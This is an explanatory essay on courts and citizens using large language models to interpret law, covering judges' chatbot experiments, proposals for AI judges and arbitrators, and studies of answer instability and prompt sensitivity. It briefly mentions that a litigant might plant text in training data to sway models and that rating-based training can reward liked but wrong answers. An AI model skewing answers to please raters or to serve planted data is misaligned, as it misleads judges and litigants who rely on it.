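# Large language models as interpreters of law: what they can do for citizens and courts, and the case for human judges

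## How courts interpret law and how language models answer

A large language model, or language model for short, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. That ability lets it answer questions and draft documents, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People now ask chatbots legal questions. A tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, a lawyer asks for precedents, and some judges have asked what a disputed word means. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, report that judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have used chatbots to interpret law, and an American appeals judge did so in 2024 in *Snell*, an insurance case. Some proposals would let a model decide disputes. Whether any of this is wise depends on which part of a court's work the model takes over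 and what the human judge still does afterwards.

### The steps of a judicial decision

Suppose a city posts the rule "No vehicles in the park" at its park gate. A warden fines a woman for cycling through, and she contests the fine. The court has to find the facts, including whether she rode the bicycle or pushed it and whether she was inside the gate. It also has to find the rule, which means the text in force that day, any exception elsewhere in the city's code, and any earlier decision (a precedent) that binds the court. It then interprets the rule by working out what "vehicles" means in it, and applies the rule by deciding whether this bicycle on this path counts as a vehicle. The judge gives reasons, usually in writing, and the losing side can appeal. Appeal courts generally leave findings of fact alone unless they look clearly wrong, but examine the law afresh, with the first judge's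 reasons in front of them.

A court usually has to interpret a disputed statute whether or not the text is ambiguous, and the court's reading stands unless the legislature amends the law, according to *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of the US Congress. The prevailing American view is that judges interpret statutes as agents of the legislature and should not substitute their own policy for its choices. Most of the argument about language models concerns the interpretation step, although people also use them at every other step.

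### An easy case, a hard case and a standard

The rule against vehicles in the park comes from a 1958 article by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took it from a 1931 Supreme Court case about whether an airplane was a "vehicle" under a law on stolen vehicles. Hart treated a car as an easy case and bicycles, roller skates and toy cars as hard ones. He wrote that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning" and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases" (reproduced in Harvard University's *Legal Theory*).

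Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, challenged the easy case by imagining patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could say whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, published a review of Schauer's article that makes the same point with a baby stroller. A stroller may well be a vehicle in plain language, but no one imagines that the rule bans it, because readers consider the rule's purpose without noticing.

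Two schools of interpretation developed around this disagreement. Textualists think judges should apply the meaning of the enacted words and leave aside the purposes or intentions behind them, while purposivists think judges should prefer the reading that serves the statute's purpose. The line between the two is less sharp in practice. In a 2017 Supreme Court case about acting federal officials, which the Congressional Research Service uses as an illustration, the majority and the dissent both began with the text of the same statute and reached opposite conclusions. People also don't belong firmly to one school. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, found that people who judged spontaneously gave weight to a rule's moral purpose, while conditions that favored analysis brought their readings closer to the text.

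Formalism is related to textualism and easy to confuse with it, but it concerns whether anything outside the law may affect the result, rather than how to read the rule. A formalist judge decides by the legal rule and precedent alone, ignoring sympathy and any other facts the law treats as irrelevant. Two drivers might take the same minivan down the same park path, one for a shortcut and the other to visit her late husband's memorial bench. If the rule has no exception for grief, the formalist fines both. Schauer thinks the quarrel between Hart and Fuller was, at a deeper level, about how formal law should be.

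The city could also have written a standard: "No one may unreasonably disturb other visitors." Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules typically take more work to write but less to use, both for the visitor wondering what she may do and for the court that later judges her. A rule can also fit its purpose badly in some cases. If the city wanted quiet, "no vehicles" bans a silent electric cart and allows a brass band. The distinction matters a good deal for a language model because a question about the rule is largely a question about a word, whereas evidence about English usage cannot settle how much noise is reasonable.

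### Where judges look for ordinary meaning

American courts usually start from ordinary meaning, which is what the words would communicate to an ordinary speaker. A statutory definition overrides this meaning, as does evidence that the legislature used a technical term. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, points out that jurists often treat ordinary meaning as a fact about how people understand a text, not how they should understand it. Chief Justice Roberts once suggested during argument that the most useful method might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Survey evidence has since reached the Supreme Court, but judges mostly rely on sources that cost less than surveys.

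The easiest way for judges to decide what a word means is to rely on their own sense of it. But people overestimate how many others share their understanding, so a judge may feel certain in a hard case. The problem is worse with old texts. Tobia borrows an example from the constitutional scholar Lawrence Solum, in which a modern reader of "twenty dollars" in the Seventh Amendment thinks of a banknote, though "dollars" almost certainly referred to Spanish silver dollars.

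Dictionaries are less neutral than they look, because a judge has to choose a dictionary and then a definition within it. Critics call the temptation to pick the convenient one "dictionary shopping." Definitions also tend to be broad. Tobia discusses one from Webster's Third that describes a vehicle as a "means of carrying or transporting something," which would include roller skates, zip lines and baby carriers.

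Context means the rest of the sentence, the rest of the statute and sometimes neighboring statutes. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the defendant had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and the law imposed a longer prison sentence on anyone who "used" a firearm in a drug crime. The Supreme Court majority held that trading a gun counted as using it, because another provision of the statute plainly applied the word "used" to guns offered for sale. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that using a firearm ordinarily means using it as a weapon. Someone who asks whether you use a cane, he wrote, is not asking whether your grandfather's walking stick hangs in the hall. Both sides relied on context, so the justices had to decide which part of it mattered more.

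Canons of construction are rules of thumb about how legislatures write, or presumptions for or against certain outcomes, and they can conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) describes two canons for reading a phrase at the end of a list. Under the first, the phrase modifies everything in the list; under the second, it modifies only the last item. The Supreme Court applied the first to a definition of automatic dialing equipment. It applied the second to a law on earlier convictions for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor," so that "involving a minor" limited only the last offense. Punctuation and structure help a court choose between canons, but the choice is still a judgment. Scholars have begun to test whether the canons match how people speak, with mixed results.

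The newest of these sources is the corpus, a large searchable collection of real text. *The Corpus and the Critics* (Lee and Mouritsen, 2021) defends corpus searches as a way to fill the gaps that dictionaries and judges' intuition leave. In an earlier search for "vehicle," Lee and Mouritsen found nearby words such as "electric" and "motor," but not "airplane" or "bicycle." Treating such an absence as evidence of what a word means is a mistake that Tobia calls the Nonappearance Fallacy. People seldom write about horse-drawn carriages as vehicles, though they would agree that a carriage is one.

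The dictionary supports the city's case against the cyclist in the park, while the corpus supports hers. Tobia's experiments suggest that the two methods also diverge for other words. Broad definitions led people to extensive readings, usage data led them to typical examples, and neither method reliably matched how ordinary people understood the terms. He doubts that better measurement alone would solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide whether a law should cover everything a word can include or only its typical cases. Since dictionaries and corpora are themselves poor guides to ordinary meaning, errors alone do not rule out using a language model.

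### How a language model produces a legal answer

Developers begin with a neural network, a layered set of calculations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They show it trillions of examples of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The finished model assigns a probability to any string of tokens by multiplying the chance of each one given all those before it:

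P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In an example from Waldon and colleagues, a good model gives "early" a high probability and "crackers" a low one as the next word after "For a long time I went to bed." For legal purposes, the text a model is trained on is a source of error. It may include repealed statutes and the law of other countries, and it leaves out anything written after some date. It also contains computer code and the output of earlier models, neither of which is evidence of how ordinary people talk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the training data of their main chatbots, so a court cannot check what it contains.

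A model trained only to predict text continues a prompt and does not reliably answer it. When Waldon and colleagues asked for a haiku about a college football team, GPT-4o wrote one. An older OpenAI model with only this training continued the request as if it came from a contest notice, offering winners a free pass to the next game. To make models answer requests, developers train them further on pairs of requests and good responses, and then on ratings that show which answers people (or other models) prefer. Training on ratings favors answers that raters like, which may not be correct. In one public set of ratings, a model offered "ring," "wing," "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung." Only "stung" rhymes, yet the annotators gave the answer 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness. The example shows how such training could introduce errors, but Waldon and colleagues did not measure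 how much it shifts answers about ordinary meaning.

Along with the user's question, the model receives any earlier messages in the conversation and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company running the chatbot adds and users normally do not see. Two judges who type the same question can therefore give the model different inputs, for instance if one of them has already sent other messages in the conversation. The company may also filter the model's output.

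Next the program turns the probabilities into words, which can involve chance. Suppose the model is asked whether a bicycle is a vehicle under the park rule, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3. A program that always takes the most likely token prints "Yes" every time. One that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities prints "No" in about three runs out of ten. It will then tend to write reasons for "No," because each token it picks becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Instability means that a model gives different answers to the same question in the same words. Prompt sensitivity means that the answer changes when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning, and always taking the most likely token does not remove it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found that slight changes of format could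 reverse a model's reading of an insurance contract.

Waldon and colleagues argue that when a language model answers a question about ordinary meaning, it is usually producing the kind of statement about words that fills its training text, such as dictionary entries, grammar lessons and forum posts. The answer can look like the result of a survey of usage, but the model can produce it without counting any uses of the word. Chatbots can now use other tools, so a developer could connect one to a corpus and have it do the count, though the court would then get the corpus's weaknesses along with its data.

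Many legal products also use retrieval, in which the program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. This helps with recent law and gives the reader sources to check. But the search may miss the controlling case or return an outdated one, and the model may misstate a document in its input. Retrieval reduces but does not eliminate hallucinations, which are fluent but false outputs, such as citations to cases that do not exist. The same process produces both hallucinations and correct answers, and the wording may not reveal the error.

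### Five uses, in rising order of stakes

The order below follows how much of a court's authority rests on the model's output.

1. **Explaining law to a citizen.** Someone asks what a notice means or whether she has a claim. Often she is a self-represented litigant, a person who brings or defends a case without a lawyer. No court relies on the answer, but a wrong deadline can lose her the case, and there may be nobody at hand to catch the mistake.
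2. **Legal research.** A lawyer or a judge's clerk asks for statutes and precedents. A careful reader can open each source and check it. A case that the model left out is much harder to notice.
3. **Evidence of what a word means.** A judge consults the model as she would a dictionary. Here she has no underlying document to open, because the answer itself is the evidence.
4. **Drafting a judgment.** The model writes some or all of the court's reasons. It matters whether the judge has already made up her mind, since a draft that arrives earlier can steer her.
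5. **Deciding the case.** The model's output settles who wins, even if a person signs it.

For the later items on the list, the usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who reviews the machine's output and has the authority to change or reject it. This authority is easy to write into a rule, but using it takes time, access to the evidence and some independent view of the answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this harder. It includes failing to notice what the machine left out. For example, a judge who reads a fluent draft about the cyclist may correct a wrong date but never learn that the city's code has an exception for bicycles.

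## Proposals for courts and judges' own trials

The best-known argument for using a language model as evidence of what a word means comes from Kevin Newsom, a judge who tried one when he got stuck. He is a committed textualist on the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. He made the argument in two concurrences, which are separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the result but wants to add something. Concurrences are not binding, so they are a fairly safe place to try out an idea.

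### The ordinary meaning of "landscaping"

James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, sank a family's trampoline into their yard. He dug a pit, put in a drain and built retaining walls topped with a decorative wooden cap. A girl later fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued Snell. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only "landscaping," a term the policy did not define. The trial court consulted dictionaries and sided with the insurer. In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit majority affirmed without deciding what "landscaping" means, because Snell had answered "No" to a question about building recreational or playground equipment on his insurance application, which Alabama law treats as part of the policy.

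In his Eleventh Circuit concurrence, Newsom described the hours he had by then spent on the word "landscaping." The dictionaries gave him no single test. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and requiring it to be done for looks would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which he had once done himself and had thought of as landscaping. Photographs of Snell's pit and trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why, and he distrusted gut decisions.

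A clerk asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer described altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and listed paths, fences and water features alongside plants, which matched Newsom's sense of the word. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes. The answer from Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, was that it depended on how broadly one defined the word and was a matter of opinion. Newsom concluded that Snell's work "just might be landscaping." The chatbots' answers pointed away from both the trial court's reading and his own reaction to the photographs, so he was not simply collecting support for a view he already held.

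Newsom's main argument for the method is that the models learn from a huge amount of everyday language, from novels to comment threads. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on more than 400 billion words. He also argued that models take account of context and can tell whether "bat" means the animal or the baseball bat. They cost little or nothing to use, so a litigant can run the same query as the judge. Surveys are too slow and expensive for most cases, and critics of corpus searches say that compilers have too much discretion over what goes into a corpus. Judges rarely explain why they preferred one dictionary definition to another, whereas Newsom printed his questions and the chatbots' answers in an appendix.

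The point about disclosure is good, because anyone can repeat his queries. But a less candid judge could run twenty queries and print only the best. The argument from training data is weaker. As Waldon and colleagues pointed out, a model can define a word without counting its uses, and ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" reads much like a dictionary entry. The companies that choose the training data also have at least as much discretion as the compilers of a corpus.

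Newsom considered four drawbacks and thought none of them fatal:

- **Hallucination.** He thought it less of a danger in a question about general meaning than in one with a specific answer, and noted that human lawyers mislead courts too.
- **Missing speakers.** People with little internet access contribute less to the training data. Dictionaries also rely on written sources, he replied, so they have a similar gap.
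- **Manipulation.** Lawyers could shop among models and prompts, and a litigant (perhaps an AI company) could try to plant text in the training data. He recommended querying several models, and doubted that anyone could secretly add enough text to matter.
- **Robot judges.** He was not suggesting that a judge should take a model's definition and apply it mechanically.

A footnote gives an example that counts against Newsom's position. In parts of the South, "toboggan" can mean a knitted cap, but ChatGPT gave only the sled. His Merriam-Webster listed both senses and labeled the cap as chiefly Southern and Midland, so for this word the dictionary better recorded how people talk in his own part of the country.

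He proposed a modest role for models, whose answers would be one more piece of evidence beside dictionaries, canons and the grammar of the text. He also decided that his trampoline question had probably been the wrong one, because a model should help with what a word generally means and leave the judge to apply it. He advised other judges to vary their prompts, report the prompts and the range of answers, and use more than one model. In his own trial, he put each question to two chatbots, apparently once, and had no survey of ordinary speakers to compare the answers against. The trial showed that chatbots can produce a sensible definition and that a judge can be open about using one, but it did not test whether the definition was accurate. The legal-writing site LawProse predicted that the concurrence would go down in history, but noted that almost all of its use of AI was dictum, meaning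 remarks that the decision did not rest on.

### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided in September 2024. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court had already applied the increase in cases where robbers kept people in place at gunpoint without touching them. The panel had to follow those decisions, although Newsom thought they were wrong.

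Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. Judges usually define each word and join the definitions, but this method fails for a phrase like "white noise," and Newsom thought that models could do better because they learn from phrases in use. ChatGPT's and Claude's answers both agreed with his own reading. Out of caution he asked Claude again and got a shorter answer with different details. This rattled him because a printed dictionary gives the same definition each time it is consulted.

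He then ran what he called a "humble little mini-experiment," asking the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new chat every time so that earlier messages could not affect the answer. All twenty answers from ChatGPT and Claude mentioned physical force, means or barriers. Gemini's did not always use those words, but its examples, such as holding, tying and locking, were also physical. The answers differed in length, structure and choice of examples. A clerk also tried OpenAI's developer tool with the temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, set to zero. That answer contrasted physical measures with "verbal commands or psychological tactics," a distinction close to the legal question in Deleon's case.

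Newsom came to see the variation as a virtue. Chatbots vary their wording by design, because most users want some variety. He argued that if you asked everyone in the street what "physically restrained" means, their answers would also vary but share a common core, and that this core is the ordinary meaning.

The comparison between repeated runs and a survey is doubtful. Thirty people in the street learned the language separately, whereas ten runs of Claude all draw from one set of probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between runs, even though people's use of the language hasn't changed. A judge can use repeated runs to check whether a model's answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Newsom also kept his wording fixed, so he tested how much the answers varied between runs but not how much they depended on the prompt's wording, which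 later studies have measured.

Some of the differences between answers could also matter legally. The first of Claude's ten answers listed blocking a person's path as a form of restraint. In the same case, Judge Rosenbaum cited decisions from other circuits that approved the longer sentence for armed robbers who had ordered people not to move and had blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank. A definition that includes blocking could matter a great deal to those defendants. The thirty answers agreed on what Hart would have called the core of the phrase, but lawyers mostly argue about the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the phrase applies.

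### ChatGPT and common knowledge

While Newsom asked about the meaning of words, judges on both sides of *Ross v. United States* (D.C. Court of Appeals, 2025) asked ChatGPT about facts. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car with the windows a few inches open on a 98-degree day. She returned after about an hour and twenty minutes, by which time firefighters had freed the dog. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, although nobody had measured the temperature inside the car and the animal control officer testified that the dog "looked fine." The majority reversed the conviction, reasoning that common sense could not replace the missing evidence.

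Judge Deahl dissented. He thought everyone knows that a dog would suffer in those conditions, and he used ChatGPT to check this. He asked whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car for that long in that heat, and ChatGPT gave an unequivocal yes. He then asked about the facts of an older case, in which the court had overturned a conviction over a German shepherd left out in the cold for five hours at 25 degrees. ChatGPT's answer amounted to "it depends." The two answers fitted his view that the court had been right in the older case and was wrong in this one.

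The majority responded with its own query, based on another earlier case in which the court had held that prosecutors failed to prove that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT put the likely value of such a car at $3,000 to $5,000, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether the evidence in a criminal case is sufficient. Deahl queried ChatGPT again, asking whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt," and got a more cautious answer that supported his position.

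Each side found support by choosing the question. Deahl's query about the dog mentioned the open windows but left out the facts in dispute, which were the officer's impression of Cinnamon and the amount of shade. The majority thought shade might have cooled the car, while Deahl thought there was hardly any. He acknowledged that ChatGPT is not a proxy for common knowledge, since it can name the forty-first element and most people can't. He claimed only that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. His three law clerks also ran the dog question, and each got an answer beginning with "Yes," which is some evidence of stability but doesn't make up for the omitted facts. Because he printed his prompts, his colleagues could test them with a counterexample, which they could not have done with a private hunch.

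Judge Howard wrote separately to approve of both uses, because neither judge had delegated the decision. He worried more about confidentiality. If a chatbot trains on what users type, a judge could reveal that she is on the panel by uploading the briefs before the court announces who will hear the case, or leak the outcome by uploading a draft opinion.

### Estimating what a contract means

Newsom took several of his ideas from *Generative Interpretation*, by the law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2024), which proposes that courts use language models to estimate the meaning of contracts. Arbel and Hoffman found the actual agreements from well-known cases and gave the disputed terms to models. In one case, after Hurricane Katrina, insurance policies excluded damage from "floods," but much of the water had come through breached levees. Courts used dictionaries and canons of interpretation to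 decide whether "flood" covered an inundation with a human cause or only a natural one. According to a review on Jotwell, the models instead draw on how other texts use the term.

The proposal is meant to settle an old dispute in contract law. Textualism is cheap and predictable. Contextualists want courts to also consider letters, earlier drafts and the negotiations, which costs more but may come closer to what the parties meant. Arbel and Hoffman think a model allows a middle path, because a court can admit a little context and measure its effect. To use made-up numbers, suppose a model given only the policy estimates a 60 percent chance that the exclusion covers a levee breach, and 85 percent once the court adds a letter from the insurer's agent. The first number indicates how ambiguous the text is, and the change indicates how much the letter matters. Arbel and Hoffman argue that such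 estimates would be cheap and accurate, and that the method could become "the new workhorse of contractual interpretation."

It is easy to accept that using a model is cheap, but much harder to establish that it is accurate, because nobody can observe what the parties intended. Agreement with the court's decision would not prove much, because these are famous cases and a model may have learned the outcome from its training text.

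Contracts have an advantage over statutes, because the parties could run a draft through the model before signing if courts were willing to read contracts this way. Bloomberg Tax's *ChatGPT Will Come for Partners' Work in Contract Law, Says Prof* raises this possibility. The parties could then reword any clause that the model misread, so its reading would be closer to something both sides had accepted. But models change faster than contracts expire. In the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, Hoffman described his work from 2023 and 2024 as "so many generations ago." A court would have to decide whether to use the model the parties had tested or a better one they had never seen.

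### A model's draft beside the judge's own

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, compared a model's work with his own finished opinion, which the appeals judges could not do. The case, *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, challenged about two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law. The trial involved around 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. As he recounts in *Judging AI* (2025), his chambers loaded this material into Merlin, a commercial document-search tool with a language model that works by retrieval.

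Rodriguez started by comparing summaries of how curbside voting works in Texas. An intern's summary used one witness's testimony from one day. Merlin took seconds to produce a summary that covered several witnesses and linked each statement to the transcript. Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and would have preferred it for an opinion, but he used Merlin's to find the relevant evidence.

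He tested drafting only after he had published his findings on the claims. He asked Merlin, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for findings of fact and conclusions of law on one claim, that a restriction on paid canvassing around mail-in ballots violated the First Amendment. The model produced twelve pages, of which two or three were relevant. The rest covered other provisions and other parties, including some no longer in the case. On standing, meaning a party's right to bring the claim, it gave generic descriptions and did not establish which plaintiffs could challenge this restriction.

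The model did apply strict scrutiny, the same legal standard as Rodriguez, but he suspected that it had picked this up from the plaintiffs, who favored that standard and had filed more briefs. Some agreement with him was also to be expected because the model's input included the parties' proposed findings and his own earlier orders. A simple score that counted the match as a success could therefore mislead. For his next attempt, he asked only for findings of fact and named the parties and topics to cover. He wrote that he had to build some of his own judgments about the case into the prompt to get relevant results.

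The draft could not anchor Rodriguez because he had already decided, and he knew the record well enough to spot what was irrelevant or thin. Few reviewers of a machine's draft will have both advantages. The trial does not show how he would have judged the same twelve pages if he had read them before deciding. It also covers only one case and one product, from when models were much weaker. Rodriguez graded the draft against his own work and knew which one the machine had written.

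The question of order came up again on appeal. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit remarked in February 2026 on a newspaper interview in which Rodriguez had discussed using AI on an election case. She wasn't sure he meant this case, but she quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment." eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026) objected that Rodriguez had turned to AI only after he and his clerks had done the work. That is true of the draft findings, but his chambers had used Merlin's search while still writing. He has since made AI part of his routine. In a Washington Post interview quoted by the blogger Althouse (2026), he said that it instantly produces chronologies that used to take his clerks up to an hour, and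 called it "an extra set of eyes."

### Letting a model decide

In *Chief Justice Robots*, written well before ChatGPT existed, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argued for a much larger role for AI. He held that if a program can write judicial opinions as persuasive as those of human judges, and is secure against hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge, regardless of how it arrives at the opinions. He expected such a judge to be cheaper and quicker, which would help people who can't afford much litigation.

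Volokh's test is a blind competition. A program and, say, ten average human performers each complete ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts assesses the results without knowing which are the program's. For judging, the tasks would be writing opinions and the experts would be retired judges. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human, because it would replace average humans. Volokh measures persuasiveness because lawyers disagree about which results are correct, but any reader can say whether an opinion convinced her.

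The program would choose a result in the same way. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then pick the result with the most persuasive opinion. In the case of the cyclist in the park, it would write the best opinion it could for her and the best it could for the city, then issue the one it predicted would convince more readers.

One objection is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Volokh replied that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders, and that if they accept an opinion's reasoning, there is little more to ask of it. That is a fair answer when the opinion includes everything relevant. It works less well when the opinion leaves out an inconvenient exhibit, because a panel that reads only the opinions can't tell that the exhibit is missing. Volokh did treat fact-finding separately, as a different skill that might be harder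 to automate.

He also proposed promoting programs in stages. If judges regularly adopted a program's drafts, it would make sense to let the program decide. But judges may adopt drafts because they are good or because of automation bias, and the adoption rate would look the same either way. The blind panel would provide better evidence. This was a thought experiment in 2019, but in January 2026 the lawyer Ehrlich (2026) wrote in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* that AI drafts tentative rulings "quickly, competently, and tirelessly," so someone could now run Volokh's competition.

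The closest practical example is in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI arbitrator" for construction cases that began after November 3, 2025, and both sides must opt in, as the lawyer Sinnott explains. It takes only disputes that can be settled on documents, which avoids questions about witnesses' honesty. Its developers trained it on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*. The law firm KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) noted that it was still limited to a narrow set of cases in May 2026.

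The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and the system summarizes them. Each side can then correct the summary before the system drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award. The American Arbitration Association (2025) therefore describes the system's output as a recommendation. The association puts the savings at more than 35 percent of the cost and 20 to 25 percent of the time.

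It is sensible to let the parties correct the summary, because they know the record and have a strong incentive to notice omissions. But they do this before the draft award exists, so only the human arbitrator checks the reasoning, and she does so with a proposed answer already in front of her. Figures on cost and time don't measure how well she checks it. It would be more useful to know how often arbitrators change the draft's outcome, and how often they would have reached a different one without the draft.

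## Tests of stability on the meaning of legal words

Newsom put one question to three chatbots ten times each, always in the same words. Researchers have run similar checks on hundreds of legal questions and have also changed the wording. Others have compared the models' answers with what ordinary people say in surveys. Newer models give steadier answers than older ones, but the evidence that their answers match the public's is much weaker.

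### The same question twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measures how often the leading language models of the time name a different winner when asked the identical question again. The paper compares the models to James Shull, a judge whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed in 2007 after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin.

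Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 federal appeals decisions in which one judge dissented, so each case had respectable arguments on both sides. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each party. It also changed the names, because the tested models had almost certainly seen the real opinions in training. The researchers then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question, with the temperature at zero and the other available settings chosen to reduce randomness. They counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

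| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the real court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

In theory, a model at temperature zero always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and nobody outside the companies can say for certain why these models' answers varied. One possible cause is that different servers add the same decimals in a different order and round them differently. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference could change which one the model prints, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

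The percentages can exaggerate instability because a 19–1 split counts the same as a 10–10 split, and GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions just short of full agreement. But 20 runs will also miss some instability. If a model gives the minority answer one time in 20 on average, there is about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 runs agree.

A legal expert also read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. In one case about commercial speech, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary. The models' answers differed on that question, but a judge who read only one of them would have found nothing wrong with it.

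The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. If their instability had been independent, the expected number of questions on which all three were unstable would have been:

500 × 0.106 × 0.430 × 0.504 ≈ 11.5

The actual number was 24. So some questions produce unstable answers from every model, but most of the instability is specific to each model, and the correlations between pairs of models were only 0.12 to 0.18. Any two models chose the same winner 70 to 79 percent of the time, though each agreed with the court only about half the time. The summaries may have favored one side, or similar training may have produced similar answers. Whatever the reason, agreement between models was poor evidence that they had reached the court's result.

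### The same question in other words

These questions were about who should win a whole case. Purushothama and colleagues tested models on whether a word in an insurance policy covers a particular loss, which is closer to Newsom's use. In one item, a policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and a minor accident damages a GPS device in the car. The model has to answer according to how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory." The 138 items were built from 46 scenarios in real policies. More than 1,300 American native speakers had already answered them in an earlier survey, with about 30 answers per item.

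The 15 models ranged from GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, to GPT-4, with versions of Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma in between. Many had little or no training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose these to test whether a huge amount of training text is enough by itself, as Newsom's argument implies.

They gave each model nine versions of each item. The plain version was "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" In others, they reversed the order to "no or yes," asked whether John was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B in either order.

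Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 items in the plain version, regardless of the scenario, which Purushothama and colleagues compare to a stopped clock. All nine versions produced the same verdict for only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and item. With the largest Llama models, changing the question from "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered" shifted the share of "covered" verdicts by about 45 percentage points.

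GPT-4 did much better than those totals suggest. It gave the same verdict in all nine versions for only five items, but in at least seven of the nine for 125 of the 138. The versions with "disagree" or "not" caused much of the inconsistency, and a question like "do you disagree that John is not covered?" would confuse many people too. The study did not test the nine versions on people, so it can't show how much worse the models were. Swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" caused far fewer reversals. Still, after the researchers excluded the four versions that caused the most trouble, the verdicts on the other five were unanimous only about a third of the time.

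This makes it easy for lawyers to try different prompts until one gives the answer they want, a risk that Newsom acknowledged. Waldon and colleagues looked for edits that would reverse the chatbots' answers about Newsom's two phrases, and found some so subtle that a judge might make them by accident.

The law professor Jonathan Choi tested fewer questions but reworded each one many more times. He took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's original article and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. He found that answers varied considerably with the phrasing of the prompt, across models and across methods of reading their output. Purushothama and colleagues point out that the machine-written paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially, so a different answer may occasionally have been correct because the question itself had changed.

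In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) replied by calculating from Choi's numbers how often the verdict flips, rather than how much the probabilities move. For GPT-4.1, they estimated that the verdict flipped in no more than 3 percent of rewordings in two of the disputes, between 2 and 9 percent in another, and between 28 and 52 percent in the remaining two. They also found that Choi's two measures of a model's leaning disagreed sharply. For one dispute, the probability of the first token implied that at least 28 percent of verdicts flipped, while the model's confidence scores implied at most 3.5 percent.

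The recount is a fair correction to the claim that models are unreliable on every question. It is less reassuring for a judge, who tends to consult a model when a word's meaning is contested. The recount does support using rewordings as a test. A judge can try a few hundred rewordings of her question to see whether the model's answer depends on the phrasing, and she should ignore the model if it does.

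### An invented example

Suppose a judge asks an imaginary model whether a bicycle is a vehicle, and for her exact wording the model has a 70 percent chance of printing "yes." She runs the question 30 times. The standard error, which measures how far her result is likely to stray from 70 percent by chance, is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.084
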